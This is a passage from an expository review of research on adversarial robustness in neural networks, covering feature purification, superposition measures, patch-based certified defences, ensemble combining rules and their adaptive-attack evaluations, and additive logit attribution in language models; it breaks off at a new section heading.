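If a network is vulnerable because it adds up many weak contributions, making it robust should shrink those contributions or stop them from acting together. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to give the original answer anyway. Researchers can then look inside the network to see what changed.

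### Faint mixtures in every neuron

The clearest case is a proof in *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) that, on certain data, ordinary training leaves a faint trace of every feature in each neuron and adversarial training removes these traces.

In their model, an input is $x = Mz + \xi$, where the columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal feature directions, $z$ gives the strength of each feature, and $\xi$ is noise. Each input contains only about $k$ of the features, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the features, with weights $w^*_j$ of similar size. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons output zero when their weighted input is below a threshold.

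After ordinary training, the weights of many neurons look like this, up to scaling and constant factors:

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}.$$

The neuron mainly detects feature $j$, but it also responds very slightly to every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture.

To see why the mixture matters, suppose there are a million features, each with a label weight of 1. Each input contains 400 of them, with strengths of +0.05 or −0.05, so its Euclidean length is 1. Each feature has its own neuron, which gives that feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0.0004. The network's score is the sum of the readings from the 400 active neurons, and the score is typically about 1 in size. On an ordinary input, the mixture changes each reading by only about 0.0004.

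An attacker now lowers all million features by 0.00002 each, a change of length 0.02. The mixture adds up these changes, so every neuron's reading falls by 0.008. The 400 active neurons together lower the score by 3.2, which reverses almost any positive answer. Without the mixture, the same attack would lower the score by 0.008, and the best attack of that length, which would change only the 400 active features, would lower it by 0.4.

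This closely matches the additive account. Small changes add up inside each neuron, and the neurons' small changes then add up in the score. The features do not overlap, so superposition plays no part. The mixture comes from gradient descent, which at each step moves the weights in whatever direction correlates with the label. The weighted sum of all the features correlates with the label, so a little of it builds up in every neuron. Attacked inputs activate the mixture, but ordinary inputs hardly do, so ordinary training does little to remove it.

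The proof holds even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting does not cause the vulnerability. The harmful direction depends on the labels, not on the network's random starting point, which explains why an attack on one network works on others. After adversarial training, the network withstands nearly every attack within the budget, although its weights have hardly changed.

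However, the mixtures contribute almost nothing to ordinary accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, weak features made the classifier more accurate, and no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. In Allen-Zhu and Li's task, a network can be both, but ordinary training doesn't find one. Allen-Zhu and Li's result therefore contradicts the prediction that removing weak terms always reduces accuracy.

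Robustness also requires the thresholds. A linear classifier that added up all million features would lose 20 from its score under the attack above, because it cannot ignore tiny changes. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that no training method can make a linear classifier robust on this data.

### Purification in image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each network normally, then adversarially, and compared each neuron's weights before and after the adversarial training. For most neurons, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.8 or higher. Different neurons in the same network usually had a similarity below 0.2. Pictures of what the neurons respond to also became cleaner, and one neuron that had responded to cars mixed with other patterns came to respond to cars alone.

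This fits the idea that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features, but the evidence is weaker than the proof. Adversarial training started from the ordinary weights, so some similarity is unsurprising. A similarity of 0.8 also allows a substantial change, unlike the vanishingly small one in the proof, because the part of the new weight vector perpendicular to the old one can be 60% as long as the whole vector.

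The accuracy figures fit the additive account better than they fit the proof. A ResNet-34 had more than 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, it had more than 65% on ordinary images and more than 42% under attack. Real networks seem to lose some accuracy on ordinary images when they are trained for robustness, as we would expect if some of the fragile patterns were useful. The loss could also come from limited data or from a network too small for the harder task.

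### Less overlap in toy networks

If attacks exploit overlap between stored features, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The attacks could again change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length.

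They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, calculated by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and dividing by the number of dimensions. A direction's length is about 1 for a fully stored feature and near 0 for an ignored one, so a network that stores 40 features in 20 dimensions scores about 2.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and confirmed that vulnerability rises with superposition. The correlation between the two was about 0.99 for the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had calculated.

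They then trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. When they examined one ordinary network and one robust network in detail, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary one. An attack activated many interfering features at once in the ordinary network but few in the robust one.

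So increasing superposition makes toy networks more vulnerable, and training them to be robust reduces superposition. The comparison at a fixed sparsity avoids a weakness of the original experiment, in which the data changed along with the overlap. But it does not show that lower overlap made the networks robust. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the training must have changed something else as well.

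Vulnerability seems to depend partly on how the features are arranged. Under the gradient-based attack that Gorton and Lewis used for their main results, vulnerability dropped sharply when the networks stored features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it did not rise steadily with superposition. Each feature in such a pair interferes only with its partner, and the interference is negative. If the partner becomes active, it pushes the feature's reading below zero, and the ReLU removes it. This may be why such pairs are less vulnerable, though Gorton and Lewis say only that some arrangements are probably more vulnerable than others. The number of features per dimension does not capture this effect because it ignores the angles between features.

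### Dropping exactly the weak features

Elimadi asked which features adversarial training removes. The toy networks again compress 100 features into 20 numbers, but here Elimadi multiplied 30 strong features by 6.0 and 70 weak ones by 0.2, and labelled the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels, 88% and 90%.

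The match is perfect, but the design nearly guarantees it. At 90% sparsity, a typical input contains three strong features with values between 5.4 and 6.0, so its length is usually around 9 or 10. The attack budget is a tenth of the average length, or about 0.94. A typical input also contains seven weak features, which are never larger than 0.2. An attacker can erase all seven with a change of length 0.5 and use the rest of the budget to create false ones.

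The networks also lose very little by dropping the weak features. The strong features are 30 times larger, so the 70 weak ones together make up only about 0.26% of the variance that the network has to reproduce. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped only if its direction is shorter than 0.01, so an ordinary network can keep just a trace of the weak features without being counted as dropping them. Under attack, keeping even that trace has almost no benefit. A better test would use features of many different strengths and check whether the networks drop a feature once the attacker can overwrite it.

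The difference in feature strength also explains why Elimadi's networks drop features while Allen-Zhu and Li's networks only clean them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, every feature that is present is stronger than the attack budget, so the attacker cannot erase it, and the network can safely keep it once the mixture is gone. Elimadi's weak features are much smaller than the budget, so they would be unreliable even after cleaning.

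Elimadi also ran an experiment with 100 features of equal strength. By the same calculation, the attacker's budget was about 0.3 to 0.4, and the features that were present had values between 0.78 and 1, so the attacker could disturb a feature but not overwrite it. Adversarial training still made the networks drop more features than ordinary training did. This result is more informative because no features were set up in advance to be removed.

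Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept ones did, and suggests that training dropped them for this reason. That is hard to tell from the finished networks, because when a feature's direction has shrunk to a length below 0.01, rescaling it to full length mostly magnifies the small remnant training left behind. Measuring interference before the features disappear would be a better test. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently drops more features, so the results at those levels do not show how general the effect is.

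### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers cannot measure the angles between them directly. They usually estimate the features with the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several ImageNet versions of ResNet-18 that had been trained against attacks of different sizes. With 8, 16 or 32 dictionary features allowed at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that activations are harder to reconstruct when a network packs in more features.

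They also counted active dictionary features. In the last part of ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 on average, images changed by a one-step attack activated 128, and images changed by a strong, many-step attack activated 351. We would expect the large increase if strong attacks worked by activating many features slightly. But a dictionary learned from ordinary activations may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation, whether or not the attack exploits overlap.

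Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition in a different way. They took each dictionary feature's share of the total activation across many inputs, $p_i$, and calculated the number of effective features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons, so a ratio above 1 means the layer uses more effective features than it has neurons.

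Bereska and colleagues checked this on 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and five neurons. Their estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values based on the networks' weights. In real networks, the count depends on the size of the dictionary and on how strongly the autoencoder limits its use of features. They therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings and advise against treating the result as a literal count.

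### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in some cases and increased it in others.

| Networks and task | Change in effective features |
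|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to double |
| Small networks, ten classes | Down by as much as 60% |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Down by as much as half |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

In tasks with three classes, the number of features often rose under mild adversarial training and fell under stronger training. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with only eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Narrowing ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in its late layers.

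The paper proposes that the effect of robustness training depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. On this account, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little capacity drops features. The paper acknowledges that some results don't fit neatly. Two-class networks sometimes had fewer effective features than three-class ones, and the layers that lost the most features differed between types of network.

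Part of the measured increase may come from the attacked images rather than from training. Bereska and colleagues calculated the overall trends from ordinary and attacked images combined, and they used stronger attacks on networks trained against stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images can activate nearly three times as many dictionary features as ordinary ones, so stronger attacks could raise the count even if training had changed nothing. The trends on ordinary images alone are therefore safer evidence of the effect of training.

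### Do the studies disagree?

Bereska and colleagues' results contradict the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, if the number of effective features is a valid measure of superposition. Their results do not directly contradict Gorton and Lewis's measurements, because the two groups measured different things.

| Measure | What it is based on | What can change it without changing overlap |
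|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | Lengths of the feature directions | Storing more or fewer features at right angles |
| Autoencoder error | How well a few dictionary features reconstruct the activations | The number of features active at once |
| Effective features | Each feature's share of the total activation | Using more features, or using them more evenly |

The two autoencoder measures can even move in opposite directions while the overlap stays at zero, meaning there is no superposition before or after training. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and stores 20 features at right angles, with ten active on every image. After adversarial training, it stores 80 features, still at right angles, with five active on every image. An autoencoder that can use only eight features at a time could not reconstruct the original activations exactly, but it can reconstruct the new ones. Its error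 therefore falls, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. If the network uses its features equally often, the number of effective features rises from 20 to 80, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more superposition.

The tasks also differ, since ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only ten on CIFAR-10. If Bereska and colleagues are right that demanding tasks make networks drop features, Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet networks should also have less superposition. The toy networks are constrained too, because they have 100 features and only 20 dimensions. Calculating both measures on the same networks would show whether any disagreement remains. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the two measures don't settle how common this kind of vulnerability is in deep networks, and they note that nobody has ruled out other causes of the lower autoencoder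 error.

An increase in features can also be consistent with the additive account. For example, the feature-averaging networks of Li, Pan and colleagues would be more robust if they detected each feature separately. With two classes and 50 kinds of image in each, that might take 100 detectors, whereas the ordinary network uses two sums. Adversarial training would then add features while removing the vulnerable sums. This could explain why Bereska and colleagues saw increases on two-class tasks, but they did not check what the additional features detect.

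If the additive account is right, adversarial training must reduce the total effect of many small, aligned changes. A network can do this by dropping features, cleaning the weights that read them, arranging them more safely or detecting them separately. To see which of these happens, researchers would have to attack a network before and after adversarial training and measure how much each contribution changes the margin. None of these studies did this in a real network.

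### The missing experiment

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, so it can't show whether reduced overlap causes robustness. A direct test would change the overlap in a realistic network without changing the network's size or accuracy, then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis say they had no method for doing this. Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap in image classifiers by narrowing a layer, but this also reduced the networks' capacity. Bereska and colleagues propose redesigning a network to limit superposition, then measuring its robustness.

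*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) may provide a suitable method. It describes how the researchers reduced the overlap between features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, adding a penalty on overlap between its feature directions. They then fixed those directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. The layers after the autoencoder can use only information that has passed through it.

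They made four versions, one without the penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties. The overlap fell as the penalty rose, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly. They also swapped individual features to see whether the effects stayed local. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then worked through the same problem about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624.

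Miller and colleagues did not measure robustness to attack, but their four versions would be a good starting point for doing so. The version without the penalty could serve as the control, since it has the same dictionary size and went through the same training. Researchers could measure the smallest change to the model's input representations that makes each version answer wrongly. They would also need to check whether the autoencoder itself blocks small changes, because it keeps only the 20 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero.

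The overlap cannot fall to zero in such a model. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at that point, and 65,536 directions of equal length in that space must have a typical cosine similarity of at least 0.02. The penalty also affects only one place in a model with 26 layers, so an attack could still exploit overlap elsewhere. If all four versions were equally easy to attack, the result would therefore be only weak evidence against superposition as a cause. If attacks needed clearly larger changes to succeed on the versions with less overlap, that would be the first direct evidence that overlap makes a realistic network vulnerable.

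## Does combining contributions differently make a model robust?

Adversarial training changes the contributions themselves. A more direct test of the additive account is to keep the contributions and change the rule that combines them. If the network is vulnerable because it uses a plain sum, a better rule should make it harder to attack.

### A classifier that really is a sum

BagNets are image classifiers designed to score each class by summing evidence from small patches of the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge built them by modifying ResNet-50, a standard classifier, so that each final feature depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier turns each patch's features into evidence for every class, and the network averages this evidence over all the patches, so its scores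 don't depend on how the patches are arranged.

With 17-pixel patches, the network's five highest-scoring classes included the correct label for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, making it about as accurate as AlexNet, a well-known deep network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. Some of the evidence the network uses is odd; for example, it often recognizes a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

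In a BagNet, the independence claim is exactly true for patches. If several changes $\delta_i$ to an image $x$ are far enough apart that no patch contains two of them, their effects on a class's logit $\ell$ add:

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta_i)\big).$$

Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this equation by blanking out squares covering about a quarter of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In VGG-16, an older network, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Parts interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks, so the independence claim fits those networks less well. Blanking out a square is also a much cruder change than an adversarial attack.

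Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence with 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. At some thresholds, the 33-pixel BagNet lost only 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, so it can mostly rely on how many patches favour a class rather than how strongly each one does.

### Limiting each vote

Limiting the size of each vote also limits what an attacker can do by changing part of the image. Suppose a network divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 17-pixel patches spaced 8 pixels apart, giving 676 patches. Each patch contributes a vote between −1 and 1, where positive votes favour the correct class over a rival. An 8-by-8-pixel sticker overlaps at most 9 patches. Each of those votes can fall by at most 2, so the sum can fall by at most 18. If the correct class leads by more than 18, no sticker of that size can reverse the result, regardless of its pattern or position.

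This kind of proof is called a certificate, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Without a limit on the size of each vote, a single patch with a vote of −1,000 could decide the result.

Something similar happens when attackers put stickers, known as adversarial patches, on images given to ordinary networks. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with stickers covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs. The share of local features that pointed to a wrong class rose much less, from 59.9% to 84.4%, but some of them gave extremely large scores to the wrong class. The attack therefore worked more through a few large contributions than through many small ones.

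The PatchGuard defence uses a network with small patches and treats unusually concentrated evidence as suspect. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero and removes the block of neighbouring patches with the most evidence for that class. The block is as large as the area a sticker could affect. PatchGuard then adds up the remaining evidence and chooses the class with the highest total.

Let $t$ be a wrong class's evidence outside the sticker's reach and $e$ the evidence the attacker creates within that reach. PatchGuard removes the strongest block, which contains at least $e$. This leaves at most $t + e - e = t$, so the attacker gains nothing by making $e$ larger. The attacker can still erase the correct class's evidence under the sticker, and PatchGuard may then remove another block of that class's genuine evidence.

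Suppose the correct class has 300 units of evidence and the wrong class has 150. If the sticker erases 40 of the correct class's units and PatchGuard removes another 35, the correct class still has more evidence, 225 units to 150. PatchGuard certifies an image if this holds for every possible position of the sticker.

The table compares PatchGuard with two earlier defences on ImageNet, for stickers covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a defence classifies correctly and can prove safe.

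| Defence | How it combines the evidence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Limits the size of each patch's evidence | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomized Smoothing | Takes a majority vote among strips of the image | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with a BagNet | Removes the strongest block for each class | 54.6% | 26.0% |

These were the best certified results in 2020. PatchGuard was provably robust on nearly half the images it classified correctly. On an easier set of ten ImageNet classes, its ordinary accuracy was 95.0% and its certified accuracy was 86.7%.

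On the full ImageNet dataset, PatchGuard correctly classifies about 55% of photographs without stickers, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of that gap seems to come from using small patches. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchGuard to defend against stickers covering 3% of the image instead of 1%, it had to remove larger blocks, but this accuracy fell only from 55.1% to 54.1%. This supports the size claim for BagNets, because removing any one block rarely changes the answer.

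The combining rule affects how well a model resists stickers. Xiang and colleagues also replaced the strip-based network's majority vote with PatchGuard's rule, and certified accuracy rose from 14.0% to 15.7%.

### When the attacker reaches every vote

The certificates above hold only if the attacker leaves most of the image unchanged. The panda attack changed nearly every pixel, so it would have altered every patch. With 676 votes between −1 and 1, the sum could then fall by as much as 1,352, so the certificates would give no protection.

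Limiting the votes might even make a faint, widespread attack easier. Suppose each patch votes either −1 or 1, and the correct class wins by 400 votes to 276. An attacker has to switch only 63 votes, and can choose patches whose evidence was almost evenly balanced. Strong evidence in the other patches can't make up for the switched votes, because every vote has the same weight.

Taking the median of the votes instead of their average has the same limitation. Suppose ten classifiers each favour the correct class by a margin of 2 logits. If an attacker lowers one classifier's margin by 30, the average falls from 2 to −1 and the answer changes, but the median stays at 2. If the attacker instead lowers every margin by 2.5, both the average and the median fall to −0.5.

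Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their task, no rule for combining the weak features avoids this problem. A different rule can help only if some contributions are hard for an attacker to change, or if the attacker cannot change enough of them together.

### Ignoring small variations

If attacks work by shifting many features slightly, a network might resist them by ignoring slight shifts. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, does this in networks that have already had adversarial training. When a feature's value $a$ is within a distance $\tau$ of its average $\mu$, MeanSparse replaces it with the average:

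$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \tau,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained or modified to resist attack, lists results for MeanSparse under the standard AutoAttack suite and under an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. In the table, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

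| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 on CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Under the adaptive attack, all three networks do slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it.

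The likely reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction of an attack without removing the vulnerability. While MeanSparse holds a feature at its average, small changes to that feature don't affect the output, so the gradient through it is zero. The adaptive attack avoids this by calculating the gradient with a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse step, though the network still applies the real step.

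Features near the edge of the ignored range may also be a problem, because a small push can move such a feature out of the range and make its value jump by about $\tau$. A network with thousands of features probably has many near the edge on any given image.

MeanSparse lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in all three networks, so the small variations it removes contributed little to ordinary accuracy. That counts against the prediction that removing weak terms lowers accuracy. But these networks had already been adversarially trained, which may have removed most of the useful weak terms.

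An earlier defence, k-Winners-Take-All, discards small contributions more drastically by keeping only the largest activations in a layer and setting the rest to zero. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger combination of attacks. On another network with the same defence, an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a newer method that raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.99 percentage points under a combination of standard attacks. MeanSparse also looked helpful under standard attacks, so an adaptive attack would better test whether this gain is real.

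### Replacing the average

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made a more ambitious attempt to replace the sum. They noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers still look mostly like those of a dog. They therefore trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions. They also gave the network copies of each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

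Averaging the predictions would allow one badly fooled layer to outweigh the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a rule called CrossMax, which has three steps:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the predictors' scores, or a fixed rank such as the third highest.

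The first test of CrossMax used ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, all easy to fool. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 6/255, the group's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 times higher with CrossMax than with standard averaging. The full defence, which also used the intermediate layers and multiple resolutions, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255. These results were close to or above the best at the time and required no adversarial training. Adding adversarial training raised them to about 78% and 51%.

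Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness disappeared under better attacks. They trained the defence with its official code and strengthened the attack step by step, testing each version on 100 images.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
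| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack designed against a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row is the most informative about the combining rule. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found images that fooled this simpler version, and then tested those images on the original defence. The images worked better against it than images designed to fool CrossMax directly. They had changed the layers' predictions enough to defeat both rules. If the average had been the weak point, the images should have failed against CrossMax.

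Zhang and colleagues don't report how the plain average did on the same images, so CrossMax may still provide a little protection. They didn't measure how far each layer's prediction moved, so we can't tell whether the attack shifted many predictions slightly or a few by a lot. They also didn't test the adversarially trained versions, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the first version of the evaluation had allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort is right that the defence keeps some robustness, since an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero under such attacks, but 11% is far below the original 72%.

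A cleaner test would attack a BagNet with faint changes to the whole image, once with its normal sum and once with each patch's evidence replaced by 0 or 1. Both versions would use the same trained network and have similar accuracy on unaltered images, so any large difference in robustness would come from the combining rule.

### What has raised robust accuracy

Changing the contributions has worked much better than changing how networks combine them. On CIFAR-10, an influential adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44.0% accuracy under attacks that make changes of up to 8/255. The best figure on RobustBench is 73.71%, from a larger network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. RobustBench's best figure on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks these two RobustBench leaders first. On ImageNet, where the usual limit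 is 4/255, the best networks had reached about 60% by 2024.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report slightly higher figures of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. They tested only with AutoAttack, but their networks use ordinary adversarial training and no unusual combining rule. For the leading networks of that kind on RobustBench, stronger attacks have lowered the AutoAttack figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, so they would probably lower these figures very little.

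Wu and colleagues also trained the same type of network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images to measure how much the synthetic images helped. Under a 40-step attack, accuracy was 56.9% with only real training images and 73.8% when 90% of them were synthetic. The network combined its contributions in the same way in both cases, so the improvement must have come from what it had learned.

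Adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks averaged 77.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary network reached 91.0%. Much of that gap comes from the ordinary network's better design and additional training data. Among networks with identical designs, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

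More data reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy but has not eliminated it. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. One trained adversarially with 20 million synthetic images has 92.2%, and 67.7% under attack. If vulnerability came only from overfitting, as Tanay and Griffin suggested, training on this much data should have removed it without lowering ordinary accuracy. The remaining loss fits the additive account better, though it could also mean that the robust task needs a larger network.

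A different combining rule can recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, nonlinearly mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it has 83.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.8% under attack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading adversarially trained network, which has the same design as the adversarially trained half of MixedNUTS. The mixture still depends on that half for its robustness.

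## Are language-model outputs sums of many weak contributions?

A BagNet is designed to add up evidence. Language models do nearly the same, because their attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each token separately) all add their outputs to the residual stream.

### Reading off each part's share

Let $C_i$ be the vector that component $i$ adds to the residual stream at the last token. The final total is $r = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n$. The model divides $r$ by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length, then multiplies the result by a vector $w_a$ for each possible next token $a$. Leaving aside a constant that some models add, the logit for $a$ is

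$$z_a = \frac{w_a \cdot r}{S} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_a \cdot C_i}{S}.$$

Replacing $w_a$ with $w_a - w_b$ gives the log-odds of token $a$ against token $b$, again as a sum with one term per component. Calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls each term the component's direct effect.

The method assigns no direct effect to a component that only passes information to later ones. For example, a head's output could represent to later layers that the question is about sport, and so determine the answer, while its direct effect is zero. The step from the residual stream to the logits is also only approximately linear, because $S$ depends on all the components together.

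### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used direct logit attribution to study how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They call a model's method additive if it meets three criteria:

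- Several components each contribute directly and independently to the right answer's logit.
- The components differ in kind, so they favour different sets of other answers.
- Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some components would choose another answer alone.

They found four kinds of component that fit this description. Subject heads read from the subject (here, the Colosseum) and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers mostly act like relation heads, raising the logits of many answers of the right type.

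The model ranks "Italy" first because it is both a country and connected with the Colosseum. The next two tokens are "Albania", a country with no special link to the building, and "Rome", which has the link but is not a country.

The same thing can happen inside one head. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head's output from the relation tokens slightly favoured the wrong word, adding 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". Its output from the subject's name added more to "basketball" than to "games", and the head's totals were 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games".

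Some subject heads act whether or not their information is relevant. When the model is asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one head still raises the score for "basketball". This supports the independence claim. Chughtai and colleagues found further support when they swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. On average, the swap did not reduce performance.

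The evidence for the size claim is weaker. After leaving out several components that lowered the right answer's logit, the researchers attributed 18% of that logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers. They then removed the direct contributions of one group at a time. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right answer, calculated from the average losses they report.

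| Relation | Intact model | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| "plays the sport of" | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

Most of these removals do severe damage. If each group counts as one term, the sum has a few large terms, and removing one often changes the answer. Each group contains several heads or layers, so the terms might be smaller and more dispensable at a finer level, but the experiment did not test that.

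### Is 4 divisible by 6?

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additivity with a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant term subtracts 1.5. The model answers "yes" if the score is positive.

The number 6 scores $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the answer is "yes". The number 4 scores $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and 5 scores $-1.5$, so both answers are "no". The model is right about every whole number, but a stray contribution of $+0.6$ raises the score for 4 to $0.1$ and changes the answer to "yes". An attacker could get the same result by raising each circuit's output by 0.3.

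The attacker could also leave the divisible-by-3 circuit alone and raise the evenness circuit's output from 1 to 1.6. The model would then classify 4 as divisible by 6, because in a sum, extra evidence of one kind can make up for missing evidence of another. If the model instead required each circuit's output to exceed 0.8, raising the evenness output would not help, and the attacker would have to raise the divisible-by-3 output by more than 0.8.

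This toy model satisfies all three of the researchers' criteria but not the size claim. Each circuit contributes 1, which is twice the margin, so removing either one would make the model get 6 wrong. A sum of many small terms behaves differently when it loses one, and arithmetic in real language models is a better example of this.

### Arithmetic from many simple rules

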